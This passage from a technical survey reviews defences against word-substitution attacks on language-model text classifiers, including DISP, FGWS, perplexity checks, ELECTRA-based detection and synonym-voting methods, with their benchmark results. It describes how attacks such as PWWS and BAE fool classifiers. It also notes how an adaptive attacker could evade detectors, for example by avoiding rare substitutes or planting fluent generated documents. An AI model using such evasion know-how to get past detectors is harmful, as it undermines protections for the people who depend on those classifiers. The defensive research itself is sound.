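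Tuck and Verma also checked whether methods that were better at locating the changed words were better at recognising attacked texts. The correlation was 0.90 on news articles and 0.72 on Yelp reviews, but only 0.26 on IMDb, too weak to distinguish from chance. Detecting attacks on long film reviews evidently does not require finding the right word. This makes the second explanation more plausible for DISP, though these experiments used different attacks and did not try to restore the text. A direct test would measure DISP's recall only on reviews that the attack caused the classifier to mislabel.

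### When opposite words fit the same gap

One of DISP's failures begins with the phrase "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", which is praise. The attack misspelled three words, as "painfulily", "funtny" and "gbad". DISP restored "painfully", but it replaced "funtny" with "silly" and "gbad" with "one", and the classifier labelled the result negative. A spelling corrector could easily have corrected "funtny", but DISP's estimator never received those letters and had to predict the word from the neighbouring tokens, one of which was also misspelled.

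Sentiment words are especially hard to recover from context. "The acting was good" and "the acting was bad" are equally ordinary sentences, so a masked language model learns to predict either word in the gap. Grammar and topic narrow the choice to words that can describe acting, but they don't show whether the reviewer liked it, which is the distinction a sentiment classifier depends on.

DISP trains its estimator to minimise squared error, which makes this worse. When several words fit a gap, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of their embeddings, weighted by probability. Suppose that one of the 300 numbers in an embedding represented sentiment, with "good" at +1 and "bad" at −1, and that "good" filled the gap 55% of the time and "bad" 45%. The best estimate of that number would be 0.55 − 0.45 = +0.1, which is nearly neutral, so the nearest word might be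 a bland one. Embeddings also tend to place opposites close together, because they occur in similar contexts, so a small error in the estimate can lead to a word with the wrong sentiment.

A wider window would help when the rest of the review makes the writer's opinion clear, but not with another of Zhou and colleagues' examples, "My reaction in a word: disappointment." The attack misspelled the last word, DISP replaced it with "that", and the classifier labelled the sentence positive. No other word in the sentence expresses an opinion, so even a perfect language model could not reliably recover the original word.

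This limits what any replacement chosen from context alone can achieve. If the surrounding text shows that a review is favourable, the classifier already has that evidence, and inserting "good" adds little. Most of the benefit comes from removing the misleading word. Hiding the word also discards useful information when the attacker has used a synonym, because "racer" is a strong clue that the original sentence was about someone running.

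### Masking words to test for an attack

If removing the misleading word does most of the work, a defence may not need to find the original. Several newer detectors hide words only to see whether the classifier changes its answer, and then flag the whole text. The method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023 and refined in 2025 counts how often refilling a gap changes the label. For a text of n words with k suggestions per word, the score is

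S = (number of refilled texts with a different label) ÷ (n × k)

A ten-word sentence with three suggestions per word produces 30 refilled texts. If nine of them get a different label, S is 0.3. The detector flags the text if S exceeds a threshold chosen on known examples.

The 2025 version saves time by testing only the 30% of words that most influence the classifier. Finding those words requires access to the classifier's internal calculations. Zhang and colleagues tested this version on equal numbers of attacked and unattacked texts. Against TextFooler, it classified 97.9% of news texts, 95.0% of IMDb reviews and 86.8% of SST-2 texts correctly. Much of this success did not depend on the suggested words. When they left the gaps blank, F1 dropped from 98.1% to 95.0% on news and from 95.1% to 93.9% on IMDb.

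The weaker result on SST-2 may be another effect of opposite words. In an unattacked sentence such as "My reaction in a word: disappointment", a language model could easily replace "disappointment" with a word of praise and change the label, which would make the sentence look attacked. A long review usually contains enough other opinions to keep the label the same.

*RTD-Guard* presents a detector that chooses which words to hide without querying the classifier. It uses ELECTRA, a language model trained with two networks. One replaces about 15% of the tokens in ordinary text with plausible alternatives, and the other learns to label each token as original or replaced, a task much like the defender's. The detector uses the second network without further training on attacks. It hides the five tokens that seem most likely to be replacements, runs the classifier on the text before and after,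 and flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its original prediction changes by more than about 0.3.

Hiding the tokens that fit their context worst avoids some of the false alarms caused by hiding influential words. In an unattacked review, the influential words include the adjectives that express its opinion, so hiding several of them can change the label. According to *RTD-Guard*, the tokens that fit worst in unattacked text are mostly names, rare terms and connecting words, and hiding them usually doesn't change the label.

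Detection results on news texts were again nearly the same whether the suspicious tokens were hidden, deleted, marked as unknown, or replaced with words from a language model.

Some of the substitutions in this test are easy to spot, such as the change from "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in one news story. But the detector did almost as well against BAE, whose substitutes fit the context better. ELECTRA's training on plausible replacements and the fragility of the attacked texts probably both help, but the results don't separate their effects.

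An attacker could make fragility less useful by continuing to edit after the label first changes. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, tried this against their own detector, which flags texts whose internal representation in the classifier is unusual. The attack continued until the text was further inside the wrong class. On IMDb, the detector's AUC fell from 97.7% to 94.7%. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked text a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unattacked one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The drop is modest, but the attacker had only partial knowledge of the defence. Zhang and colleagues argue, but did not test, that their detector would make an adaptive attack harder because the attacker would need a text that keeps its wrong label after refilling.

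### Perplexity

A simpler detector scores the whole text with a language model and never consults the classifier. Wilcox-O'Hearn proposed a similar check in 2014. The usual measure is perplexity,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

where n is the number of words and each probability depends on the words that come before. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely words. A badly chosen substitute has a low probability and raises the total.

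Perplexity averages over all the words in a text, which weakens the signal from a single substitution. If a substitution makes one word 1,000 times less probable and leaves the others unaffected, it multiplies the perplexity of an n-word text by 1,000^(1/n). That is an increase of 44% in a 19-word text but under 3% in a 262-word review. Ordinary reviews differ in perplexity by far more than 3%, so a threshold that catches the attack would also flag many unaltered texts.

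Yoo and colleagues tested perplexity from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as a detector and judged it inadequate. They set the threshold so that 10% of unattacked texts raised a false alarm. Against TextFooler on a BERT classifier, the method detected 75.7% of attacked news texts, 48.7% of IMDb reviews and 31.7% of SST-2 texts. Long texts are not the only difficulty, since detection was worst on the shortest texts. A short text has few words to average over, so one unusual but legitimate word can raise its perplexity a great deal.

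*RTD-Guard*, from March 2026, contains the newest test found of perplexity as a way to detect word substitutions. The table shows the share of attacked texts that GPT-2 perplexity caught at the same 10% false positive rate. A detector that guessed at random would catch 10%. The last column shows the ELECTRA-based detector's lowest result on the three collections.

| Attack | Perplexity, news | Perplexity, IMDb | Perplexity, Yelp | ELECTRA-based detector, lowest |
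|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 69.5% | 43.9% | 39.8% | 97.5% |
| PWWS | 66.2% | 33.3% | 37.6% | 97.6% |
| BAE | 23.0% | 23.7% | 17.8% | 98.0% |
| TF-adj | 31.4% | 24.6% | 13.9% | 96.3% |

Perplexity works moderately well on news texts attacked with TextFooler or PWWS, which choose synonyms with less regard for fluency. It catches fewer than a third of the texts attacked with BAE or TF-adj, and on Yelp reviews it does little better than guessing against TF-adj. Much of its success therefore depends on the attacker leaving odd words in the text.

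At this false positive rate, even the ELECTRA-based detector would have a precision of only about 1% if one text in a thousand were attacked. The test is also less current than its date suggests, because it uses attacked texts that Yoo and colleagues published in 2022 and a language model from 2019. A current model would estimate probabilities much better, which might make odd substitutions stand out more, but the experiment can't show by how much.

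An attacker trying to evade both perplexity and fragility checks has somewhat conflicting aims. When Yoo and colleagues pushed their TextFooler attacks deeper into the wrong class, the AUC of perplexity on IMDb rose from 76.9% to 79.0%, probably because the stronger attack changed more words. But that attack was not designed to keep perplexity low, which is easy for an attacker who writes whole passages with a language model. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested generated documents planted in a search collection. The malicious financial texts had lower average perplexity than the genuine ones, and the detector's AUC was 19.7%, far worse than guessing.

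## Replacing rare words with common ones

Perplexity catches attacks that leave odd words in a text, but a defender can also look for odd words without a language model, by counting how often each word occurs in the classifier's training data. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues found in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) that synonym attacks usually replace common words with rarer ones. Their defence, frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), therefore replaces the rare words in a text with common words of similar meaning and runs the classifier again. If the classifier's confidence in its first answer drops sharply, FGWS flags the text as attacked.

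### The frequency gap

Mozes and colleagues ran four attacks on RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, and counted how often each replaced word and each substitute occurred in the training data. They expressed a word's frequency as φ, the natural logarithm of its count. When PWWS attacked IMDb reviews, the replaced words had a mean φ of 6.9, which corresponds to about 990 occurrences, and the substitutes had a mean φ of 4.4, or about 80. The substitutes were therefore about 12 times rarer.

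Two of the other attacks are simple baselines that take synonyms from WordNet. One picks a synonym at random, and the other picks the synonym that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the true label. The fourth, the genetic attack, keeps a population of edited texts, changes them one word at a time and builds on the most successful. The last column of the table leaves out substitutes that never occur in the training data.

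| Attack on IMDb | Mean φ, replaced words | Mean φ, substitutes | Times rarer | Times rarer, without unseen words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random synonyms | 7.6 | 3.4 | 67 | 25 |
| most damaging synonyms | 7.6 | 3.6 | 55 | 25 |
| genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 16 | 12 |
| PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 12 | 7 |

Random synonyms produce the widest gap, although that attack uses neither word frequency nor the classifier. This is probably because people write mostly common words, while a thesaurus lists every synonym once, however rare, so almost any random swap leads to a rarer word. The gap therefore comes mainly from where attackers get their synonyms, and an attacker who considered frequency when choosing them could narrow it.

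Substitutes and original words also overlap considerably in frequency. For PWWS on IMDb, the gap is only about one standard deviation, so many substitutes are more common than many of the words the attack replaced. On the short SST-2 reviews, the PWWS substitutes were about seven times rarer than the originals, but only about twice as rare excluding unseen words. A detector that flagged words for rarity alone would make many mistakes, especially with names and technical terms, so FGWS also checks whether the rare words affect the classifier's answer.

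### How FGWS works

Let X be the text, y the label that the classifier first gives it, and f_y(X) the classifier's confidence in that label. FGWS first selects the words that are rarer than a threshold δ:

E = { x in X : φ(x) < δ }

For each selected word x, it assembles a candidate set S(x) from the word's WordNet synonyms and its K nearest neighbours in GloVe, a widely used collection of word embeddings. K is six for IMDb and eight for SST-2. FGWS then finds the most frequent candidate,

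x′ = the word w in S(x) with the largest φ(w)

and puts x′ in place of x if φ(x′) > φ(x). When it has done this for every selected word, it has a new text X′, and it flags the original as attacked if

f_y(X) − f_y(X′) > γ

Mozes and colleagues set γ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of a set of unattacked texts. They chose δ by attacking the same set with the most damaging synonyms and picking the value that gave the best detection. FGWS therefore needs some attacked examples, but it has no neural network of its own to train.

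In one of their examples, RoBERTa labels the SST-2 phrase "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS changes "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and RoBERTa then labels the phrase negative with 56.3% confidence. Both new words are rare, so FGWS replaces each with its most frequent candidate. These are "smart" and "sweet", so FGWS recovers the original phrase exactly. Confidence in "negative" drops from 56.3% to 0.1%, and FGWS flags the text. DISP changes "impertinent" to "little" and misses "odoriferous", but RoBERTa still labels the result positive, with 79.3% confidence.

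FGWS recovers "smart" because it uses the same source of synonyms as the attack. PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet, where "smart" can mean cheeky and "sweet" can describe a smell, and FGWS follows the same links back. FGWS doesn't compare spellings, so it is unaffected by the four-edit distance that kept a dictionary checker from recovering "best". But the attack is also crude. "A impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy" is ungrammatical, and a reader might not read it as praise.

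The defence can work without recovering the original word. In "first good then bothersome", the genetic attack replaced "bothersome" with "galling", which changed RoBERTa's label from negative to positive. FGWS then replaced "galling" with "annoying", and the label changed back to negative.

FGWS ignores context, unlike the other correctors described so far that can change a valid word. It would replace "odoriferous" with the same word in a perfume advertisement as in a film review. As a result, it often damages sentences that nobody has attacked. In one IMDb review, it changed "i wholeheartedly recommend this dvd" to "i disagree recommend this dvd", and "tumble driers" to "fall dryer". These and several other changes moved RoBERTa's prediction from positive with 99.4% confidence to narrowly negative. In an SST-2 review, it changed the name of the skateboarder Tony Hawk to "kevin pitch" and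 "jersey shore techno" to "new sea music", which also reversed the predicted label.

However, much of the damage does not change the classifier's prediction. FGWS turned "the same 15 cent stump speech" into "the same 15 cent stamp words", and RoBERTa still labelled the review positive with full confidence.

FGWS can undo a substitution only if the substituted word is rare and has a useful synonym. "Way" is too common to fall below any sensible frequency threshold, so FGWS would leave "moviemaking at its way" unchanged. "Aggrandize" is rare enough, but its synonyms are words like "embellish", so replacing it would not restore "best". If "racer" fell below the threshold, its most frequent neighbour might well be "driver" rather than "runner".

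### Results beside DISP

The attacks in this experiment were much stronger than the one-word edits that Zhou and colleagues used in their main tests of DISP. The genetic attack and the two baselines could change up to a fifth of the words in a text, and PWWS had no limit. Without an attack, RoBERTa's accuracy was 93.4% on IMDb and 94.9% on SST-2. The table leaves out the random-synonym attack, which lowered accuracy only to about 87% on both datasets.

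| Data and attack | After-attack accuracy | Restored, DISP | Restored, FGWS | F1, DISP | F1, FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, most damaging synonyms | 41.5% | 81.0% | 85.9% | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| IMDb, genetic | 47.7% | 74.1% | 80.6% | 78.3% | 85.4% |
| IMDb, PWWS | 41.0% | 68.7% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 82.3% |
| SST-2, most damaging synonyms | 68.9% | 80.8% | 84.8% | 76.3% | 80.3% |
| SST-2, genetic | 40.8% | 60.1% | 61.7% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
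| SST-2, PWWS | 57.4% | 71.0% | 78.2% | 69.6% | 74.2% |

FGWS recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost to PWWS on IMDb. It detected 76.4% of the attacked reviews with a false positive rate of 9.3%, while DISP detected 66.2% at almost the same false positive rate. This is striking because FGWS uses only a word count and a thesaurus, while DISP relies on two BERT networks. However, the comparison somewhat favours FGWS. Mozes and colleagues chose its threshold using damaging WordNet synonyms, which resemble those of PWWS, and they acknowledge that DISP also handles misspellings.

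Both methods had an F1 of 67.7% against the genetic attack on SST-2, and each recovered less than 40% of the lost accuracy. FGWS detected 57.0% of the genetic attacks on SST-2 and 65.6% of the PWWS attacks, even though the genetic attack's substitutes were about 12 times rarer than the originals and those of PWWS only seven times rarer, so the size of the frequency gap can't explain the weak result. The candidate sets may explain it better. A word that PWWS has replaced is always among the WordNet synonyms of its substitute, but the genetic attack takes its substitutes from an embedding space, where the original word may not be among the eight neighbours that FGWS considers.

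Mozes and colleagues also tested two older kinds of neural classifier, which PWWS damaged far more severely. On IMDb, it cut the accuracy of one, an LSTM, from 83.1% to 1.6%. FGWS raised this to 57.1%. A simpler defence, which replaced each word missing from the training data with a random related word, reached only 17.3%. FGWS probably did better partly because it chose the most frequent candidate, but it also replaced rare words that the classifier had seen in training, which the simpler defence left alone.

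Replacing rare words had little effect on accuracy on unattacked text. When the classifier was always given the text after replacement, RoBERTa lost 0.2 points of accuracy on IMDb and 1.8 points on SST-2. The largest loss was 2.9 points, for the LSTM network on SST-2, while the same network gained a point on IMDb. Accuracy probably falls more on short reviews because a single bad replacement can remove much of the evidence.

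### When few of the texts are attacked

Mozes and colleagues measured an F1 of 82.3% for PWWS on IMDb by drawing equal numbers of attacked and unattacked texts, repeating the draw 10,000 times and averaging the scores. The detector may not score as well where attacks are less common.

As with any detector, precision falls when attacks are rarer. If a share p of the texts is attacked, and the detector flags a share t of the attacked texts and a share u of the others, then

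precision = p·t ÷ ( p·t + (1 − p)·u )

For PWWS on IMDb, FGWS flags 76.4% of attacked reviews (t = 0.764) and 9.3% of unattacked ones (u = 0.093). Suppose that 1% of 10,000 reviews are attacked. FGWS then flags about 76 of the 100 attacked reviews and about 921 of the 9,900 others, so only about 8% of its 997 flags are correct. The table repeats the calculation for other proportions of attacked reviews.

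| Share of texts attacked | Correct flags per 10,000 texts | False flags per 10,000 texts | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,820 | 465 | 89.1% | 82.3% |
| 10% | 764 | 837 | 47.7% | 58.7% |
| 1% | 76 | 921 | 7.7% | 13.9% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 929 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Yoo and colleagues observed the same effect in an experiment. With equal numbers of attacked and clean IMDb reviews, FGWS had an F1 of 80.6% against TF-adj. With about nine clean reviews for every attacked one, F1 dropped to 60.1%, although FGWS detected nearly the same share of attacks.

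A stricter threshold reduces false positives but misses more attacks. When Mozes and colleagues reduced the false positive rate to 5% or 1%, FGWS detected between 33.6% and 90.0% of the attacked IMDb reviews, depending on the attack and the setting. If 1% of reviews were attacked and FGWS detected 33.6% of them with a 1% false positive rate, about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

How much the false flags matter depends on what happens to the flagged texts. Yoo and colleagues recommend discarding them when the aim is to measure public opinion, because even a correctly labelled attack expresses the attacker's opinion rather than a customer's. With FGWS, this would discard about one in eleven genuine reviews, and it could bias the results if people who use unusual words hold different opinions from everyone else. The alternative is to keep the flagged reviews and classify them after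 replacement. RoBERTa's reported net loss on unattacked IMDb reviews is 0.2 points when every review goes through replacement. Replacing words only in flagged reviews would lose no more than that, unless the errors that replacement corrects are mainly in unflagged reviews.

### Substitutes that are not rare

FGWS does not replace words whose frequency is δ or higher, so an attacker can defeat it by using only substitutes that are at least that common. Mozes and colleagues tested a version of this strategy in a preliminary experiment, where they allowed attacks to use only substitutes as frequent as the words they replaced. This restriction made the attacks substantially less successful because it left fewer candidates. They published no figures for the experiment and left open whether FGWS would detect the attacks that still succeeded.

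The result offers some reassurance, since an attacker must give up some success to avoid detection. But a substitute does not have to be as common as the original, only common enough to be above the threshold. In one IMDb review, the genetic attack changed "the same old killings" to "the same ancient killings", which reads naturally but turned a negative label into a positive one. "Old" occurs about 3,000 times in the training data and "ancient" about 160 times. FGWS left the whole review unchanged, probably because 160 occurrences were enough to put "ancient" above the threshold.

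FGWS can also change the wrong word. PWWS altered "the spark of special anime magic here is unmistakable and hard to resist" so that "magic" became "deception" and "hard to resist" became "laborious to hold". FGWS left all the substitutes in place and replaced "unmistakable", the reviewer's own word, with "subtle". This raised RoBERTa's confidence in the wrong label from 84.4% to 97.8%. "Subtle" is nearly the opposite of "unmistakable", so replacing a word with its neighbour in an embedding space can reverse part of a sentence's meaning.

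Yoo and colleagues provide better evidence on less obvious substitutes, because their benchmark includes BAE, which picks words that fit the context, and TF-adj, which accepts only very close synonyms. They used examples of each attack to choose a separate frequency threshold for it, which gave FGWS an advantage it would rarely have in practice. The table gives FGWS's detection rates against attacks on BERT when it flagged 10% of unattacked texts.

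| Attack | News | IMDb | Yelp | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 91.0% | 88.2% | 88.9% | 79.9% |
| TextFooler | 82.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% | 60.8% |
| TF-adj | 63.8% | 72.6% | 79.7% | – |
| BAE | 64.3% | 62.1% | 62.4% | 34.7% |

FGWS does best against PWWS in every column and worst, or nearly worst, against BAE. Yoo and colleagues attribute the drop for BAE and TF-adj to the method's reliance on rare words. This is plausible for BAE, because its masked language model tends to suggest common words. FGWS may also do poorly against BAE because BAE's substitutes need not be synonyms of the originals. Even if FGWS selects such a substitute, the original may be missing from the candidate set.

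These detection rates cover only successful attacks, and the attacks differ greatly in how often they succeed. The table therefore shows how many attacks both fool the classifier and escape detection for every 100 texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. Each figure is the attack's success rate multiplied by the share of successful attacks that FGWS misses.

| Attack | Successes, IMDb | Undetected, IMDb | Successes, SST-2 | Undetected, SST-2 |
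|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99 | 15 | 96 | 38 |
| PWWS | 97 | 11 | 87 | 17 |
| BAE | 64 | 24 | 61 | 40 |
| TF-adj | 11 | 3 | 5 | – |

On IMDb, BAE fools the classifier far less often than TextFooler does, but more of its attacks get past FGWS. TF-adj gives the opposite result. FGWS catches a smaller share of its attacks than of TextFooler's, but its strict rules leave it so few usable synonyms that only three attacks in 100 would fool the classifier undetected. This agrees with what Mozes and colleagues found when they restricted word frequency. Limiting substitutes can make an attack harder to detect but less dangerous overall, so the detection rate alone is a poor measure of the threat.

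None of these attacks was designed to evade FGWS. Yoo and colleagues made stronger versions of TextFooler and PWWS to attack their own detector, but both FGWS and perplexity detected these slightly better than the originals. The AUC of FGWS on IMDb rose from 87.1% to 87.9% for TextFooler and from 90.8% to 92.2% for PWWS. An attacker aware of FGWS would simply remove rare words from the list of possible substitutes. Without the classifier's training data, the attacker could estimate word frequencies from any large collection of similar reviews. The experiments give little indication of how many attacks would still succeed under that restriction.

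### Later comparisons

FGWS became a standard baseline, and most later methods have beaten it on average. Yoo and colleagues' detector caught 93.8% of the BAE attacks on IMDb, compared with 62.1% for FGWS. However, it needs access to the classifier's internal calculations, and it did worse than FGWS against PWWS on news and especially on SST-2 (54.3% compared with 79.9%). Using word frequencies can still work better than a more elaborate method when attacks leave rare synonyms in short texts.

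*Text-Defend* (Omar and Sukthankar, 2023) compares FGWS with two other detectors, but its results can't count as independent evidence about FGWS. It proposes a detector based on the local outlier factor, which measures whether a data point lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do, and tests it alongside FGWS and DISP on three attacks. It concludes that FGWS was generally better against the genetic attack and the new detector better against TextBugger and DeepWordBug. However, for one classifier on one collection of film reviews, all 18 of the figures for FGWS and DISP are identical to figures that Yoo and colleagues had published a year earlier for a different collection, classifier and set of attacks. The earlier figures that match DISP's were for perplexity. The reason for the match is unclear, but separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce it.

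*RedHerring Attack* (2025) provides a more useful check. It reports a new run of FGWS on balanced sets from four collections, with 1,000 attacked and 1,000 original texts in three of them and 436 of each in SST-2. FGWS classified between 80% and 90% of the texts correctly. The rates that Mozes and colleagues reported for PWWS on IMDb imply an accuracy of about 84% on a balanced set. Other people therefore seem able to reproduce the original results, at least on the kind of test FGWS was designed for.

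*RTD-Guard*, from March 2026, contains the most recent comparison found. Its ELECTRA-based detector had an AUC of 98.1% against BAE on IMDb, while FGWS had 70.9%. Because the test reused the attacked texts of Yoo and colleagues, its figures for FGWS are almost the same as theirs and don't confirm them independently. In new measurements of speed, FGWS took 78.3 seconds to check 2,444 news texts, although it is the simpler method, and the ELECTRA-based detector took 35.3 seconds. These times may depend heavily on how each program looks up words.

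*Lexicon-Based Random Substitute and Word-Variant Voting Models for Detecting Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares FGWS with two defences that replace words at random. One draws random synonyms and takes a vote over several versions of the text. The other, which the study introduces, replaces about a third of the words, apart from very common ones such as "the", with any words from the classifier's training data, not just synonyms. It makes nine versions and averages the classifier's predictions. The study tested three attacks (PWWS, TextFooler and BAE) on three classifiers, using IMDb and Yelp reviews. The results below are averages over all of these tests.

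| Defence | Restored accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 70.3% | 74% |
| random synonyms with voting | 75.7% | 77% |
| random words from the training data | 83.7% | 83% |

On average, FGWS came last on both measures. Its recall was about ten points below its precision, so it missed more attacks than it raised false alarms. But on Yelp, FGWS and the random synonyms restored accuracy better than the random words did, and with BERT as the classifier, FGWS came closer to the winner.

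Unrelated words may have worked better than carefully chosen synonyms because the attacked texts are fragile, as the masking experiments suggested. If so, almost any disturbance can break the attack, and the defence need not recover what the writer meant, provided that enough of the review survives to show the writer's opinion. Long film and business reviews usually repeat that opinion several times, but a one-line review might no longer show it after losing a third of its words. The study included no collection of such short texts.

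The same study trained another classifier to combine the outputs of all three defences. The highest restored accuracy was 93.2% and the highest F1 was 86.3%, though the paper's conclusion gives both as 93.2%. In most cases the combination was more accurate on attacked reviews than the original classifier was on unattacked ones. This calls for caution, because a defence that only undid the attack would normally do no better than the classifier's original accuracy. The combining classifier was trained on examples of the same three attacks, so its results don't show how it would perform against a new one, such as an attack that avoids rare words.

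## Rewriting the text without deciding which word was changed

Most of the defences described so far have to find the changed word, and they often miss it. A defender can instead skip the search and transform the whole text before classifying it. For an original text x with true label y, an attacked version x′, a transformation T and a classifier F, the aim is

F(T(x′)) = F(T(x)) = y

The surest way to do this is to make T(x′) and T(x) identical, so that the classifier never receives the attacker's change. The two transformed texts can also differ, as long as the classifier gives them the same label. The drawback is that T changes every text, attacked or not.

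### One code for each group of synonyms

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, try to make the original and altered texts identical. Their Synonym Encoding Method replaces each word with a code shared by its synonyms, much as Jones and colleagues gave one code to words with possible typos in common. If "film" and "movie" share a code, swapping them doesn't change the classifier's input.

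The method starts from GloVe word embeddings and applies counter-fitting, which moves synonyms closer together and opposites further apart. This makes "good" and "bad" less likely to end up with the same code. A word's synonyms are then its nearest neighbours, up to ten of them, within a distance of 0.5. The program goes through the dictionary from the most frequent word to the rarest:

1. If the word already has a code, the program moves on.
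2. If the word has no code but some of its synonyms do, it takes the code of the nearest one. If none of them has a code, the word becomes its own code.
3. The program gives the same code to every synonym that still lacks one.

Suppose the synonyms of "film" are "movie" and "picture", and those of "image" are "picture" and "photo". The program starts with "film", the most frequent word, and uses it as the code for "film", "movie" and "picture". When it reaches "image", it finds that "picture" already has the code "film", so it gives "image" and "photo" that code too. "The image was blurred" then becomes "the film was blurred". Such chains can make a group grow until it includes words that clearly aren't synonyms. Depending on the order in which the program processes the words, a group of synonyms can also end up with two codes, and swapping a word with one code for a word with the other still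 changes the classifier's input. On IMDb, going from frequent to rare words gave much better protection than a random order.

The defender has to retrain the classifier because it will receive only codes as input. This retraining uses the original texts and doesn't require attacked examples. Running the defence then takes very little computation, since each word requires only a table lookup. But the method can't protect a classifier that the defender rents and can't retrain.

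Wang, Jin and colleagues attacked the ordinary and encoded classifiers, using 200 texts for each. The table shows accuracy on unattacked texts and under the PWWS attack. AG's News has four topics and Yahoo! Answers has ten. The Bi-LSTM is an older recurrent network.

| Data and classifier | Unattacked, ordinary | Unattacked, encoded | PWWS, ordinary | PWWS, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, Bi-LSTM | 88.2% | 87.6% | 1.8% | 76.1% |
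| IMDb, BERT | 92.3% | 89.5% | 40.7% | 89.3% |
| AG's News, BERT | 94.6% | 94.1% | 68.0% | 88.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers, BERT | 77.7% | 76.2% | 34.3% | 66.8% |

Encoding protected BERT almost completely on IMDb. Its accuracy was 89.3% under each of the three attacks tested, which suggests that the attackers' swaps rarely changed a code that mattered. This may be due as much to the attacks as to the defence. Wang, Jin and colleagues built the synonym sets for all methods from the same counter-fitted embeddings. If that included the attacks, the encoder had already given the same code to many of the words an attacker could swap. An attacker who took substitutes from a masked language model could more easily find words with a different code. "Best" and "way", for example, are not synonyms and would probably have different codes.

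To check whether merging words loses too much meaning, the researchers replaced 10% of the words in news texts with random ones. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell by only 2.4%, so they concluded that the loss hardly matters. This conclusion is reasonable for news topics, because an article about football contains many other words about football, but a review's sentiment may depend on one or two words. With BERT, encoding lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on unattacked IMDb reviews and only 0.5 on news, which fits this explanation.

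### Voting over random substitutions

Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, used random synonyms instead of a fixed code. In each round of training, their program replaces some of the words in every text with randomly chosen synonyms, so the classifier learns from many variants of each example. The program also makes random substitutions once in each new text before classifying it. Under the PWWS attack, this raised a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDb from 13.5% to 81.2%, with no loss on unattacked reviews. But the method requires retraining, and each result depends on a single random draw, so the same review might get different labels if classified twice.

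Taking a vote over many random versions of a text makes the result more stable. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) does this with an unmodified classifier. The program skips the most common words, such as "the", and randomly picks other words amounting to 60% of a news text or 80% of an IMDb review. It replaces each with a random synonym from WordNet or counter-fitted embeddings. It makes 25 such copies and adds up the classifier's scores for each label. If the label with the highest total differs from the one the classifier gave the original input, the program flags the input as attacked and returns the label with the highest total.

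*CHECKHARD* (Nguyen-Son, Ung and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which PWWS turned "A warm, funny, engaging film" into "A warm, laughable, charter film", and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative. The table shows how a vote over five copies might go. The copies and all the scores are invented.

| Text | Positive score | Negative score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| attacked: A warm, laughable, charter film | 0.4 | 0.9 | negative |
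| A warm, amusing, charter movie | 1.4 | 0.5 | positive |
| A mild, laughable, engaging film | 1.1 | 0.6 | positive |
| A warm, ridiculous, charter film | 0.2 | 1.3 | negative |
| A tender, funny, hire film | 1.9 | 0.2 | positive |
| A mild, laughable, charter movie | 0.3 | 0.7 | negative |
| **Total of the five copies** | **4.9** | **3.3** | **positive** |

None of the five copies matches the original sentence, and two of them still get the wrong label. But the vote comes out positive, so the program flags the input and corrects its label.

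Voting strengthens whichever label most copies receive. If each copy independently had a 60% chance of getting the right label, the majority of 25 copies would be right about 85% of the time, but with a 40% chance per copy, this would fall to about 15%. The effect is weaker in practice because real copies share many words and so are not independent. The defence therefore depends mainly on the random synonyms disrupting the attack in more than half of the copies.

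Wang, Xiong and He argue that they can do this because an attacker chooses the substitutes to work together. In a preliminary test on news texts, they replaced 40% of the words with a marker for unknown words. A simple classifier still labelled over 90% of the unattacked texts correctly, and it recovered the right label for half of the attacked ones. With BERT as the classifier and TextFooler as the attack, the full method gave these results:

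| Data | Unattacked, no defence | Unattacked, with vote | After-attack accuracy | Restored, FGWS | Restored, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 94.9% | 94.6% | 61.3% | 89.2% | 92.5% |
| IMDb | 91.9% | 92.1% | 9.5% | 83.0% | 89.1% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 76.7% | 75.8% | 17.9% | 66.0% | 71.6% |

The vote beat FGWS on all three collections and hardly affected unattacked texts. It also remained effective in a smaller test in which the attacker could query the defence. However, voting over random synonyms did less well in the 2025 comparison described earlier.

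The copies can be close to nonsense. In one copy of a news report about a security flaw in web browsers, the "puts" in "puts users at risk" became "blue". Wang, Xiong and He acknowledge that neither their method nor DISP nor FGWS really recovered the original report, although all three led to the right label. This loss of meaning matters little as long as the program discards the copies after the vote. The main drawback is that the classifier has to process 26 texts for every input, so a company that pays for each request would pay 26 times as much. Accuracy levelled off at about ten copies, so using fewer might work nearly as well.

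*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses random copies to give a mathematical guarantee. The copies of an original text and of its attacked version come largely from the same pool, so if one label has a big enough majority among the copies, no permitted combination of synonym swaps can overturn it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) notes that this works even for classifiers that read letters or word fragments, which an earlier kind of guarantee could not cover. The procedure involves training a classifier on altered sentences. The guarantee covers only substitutes in the defender's list of synonyms, and an attacker can use others.

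### Back-translation and TextShelter

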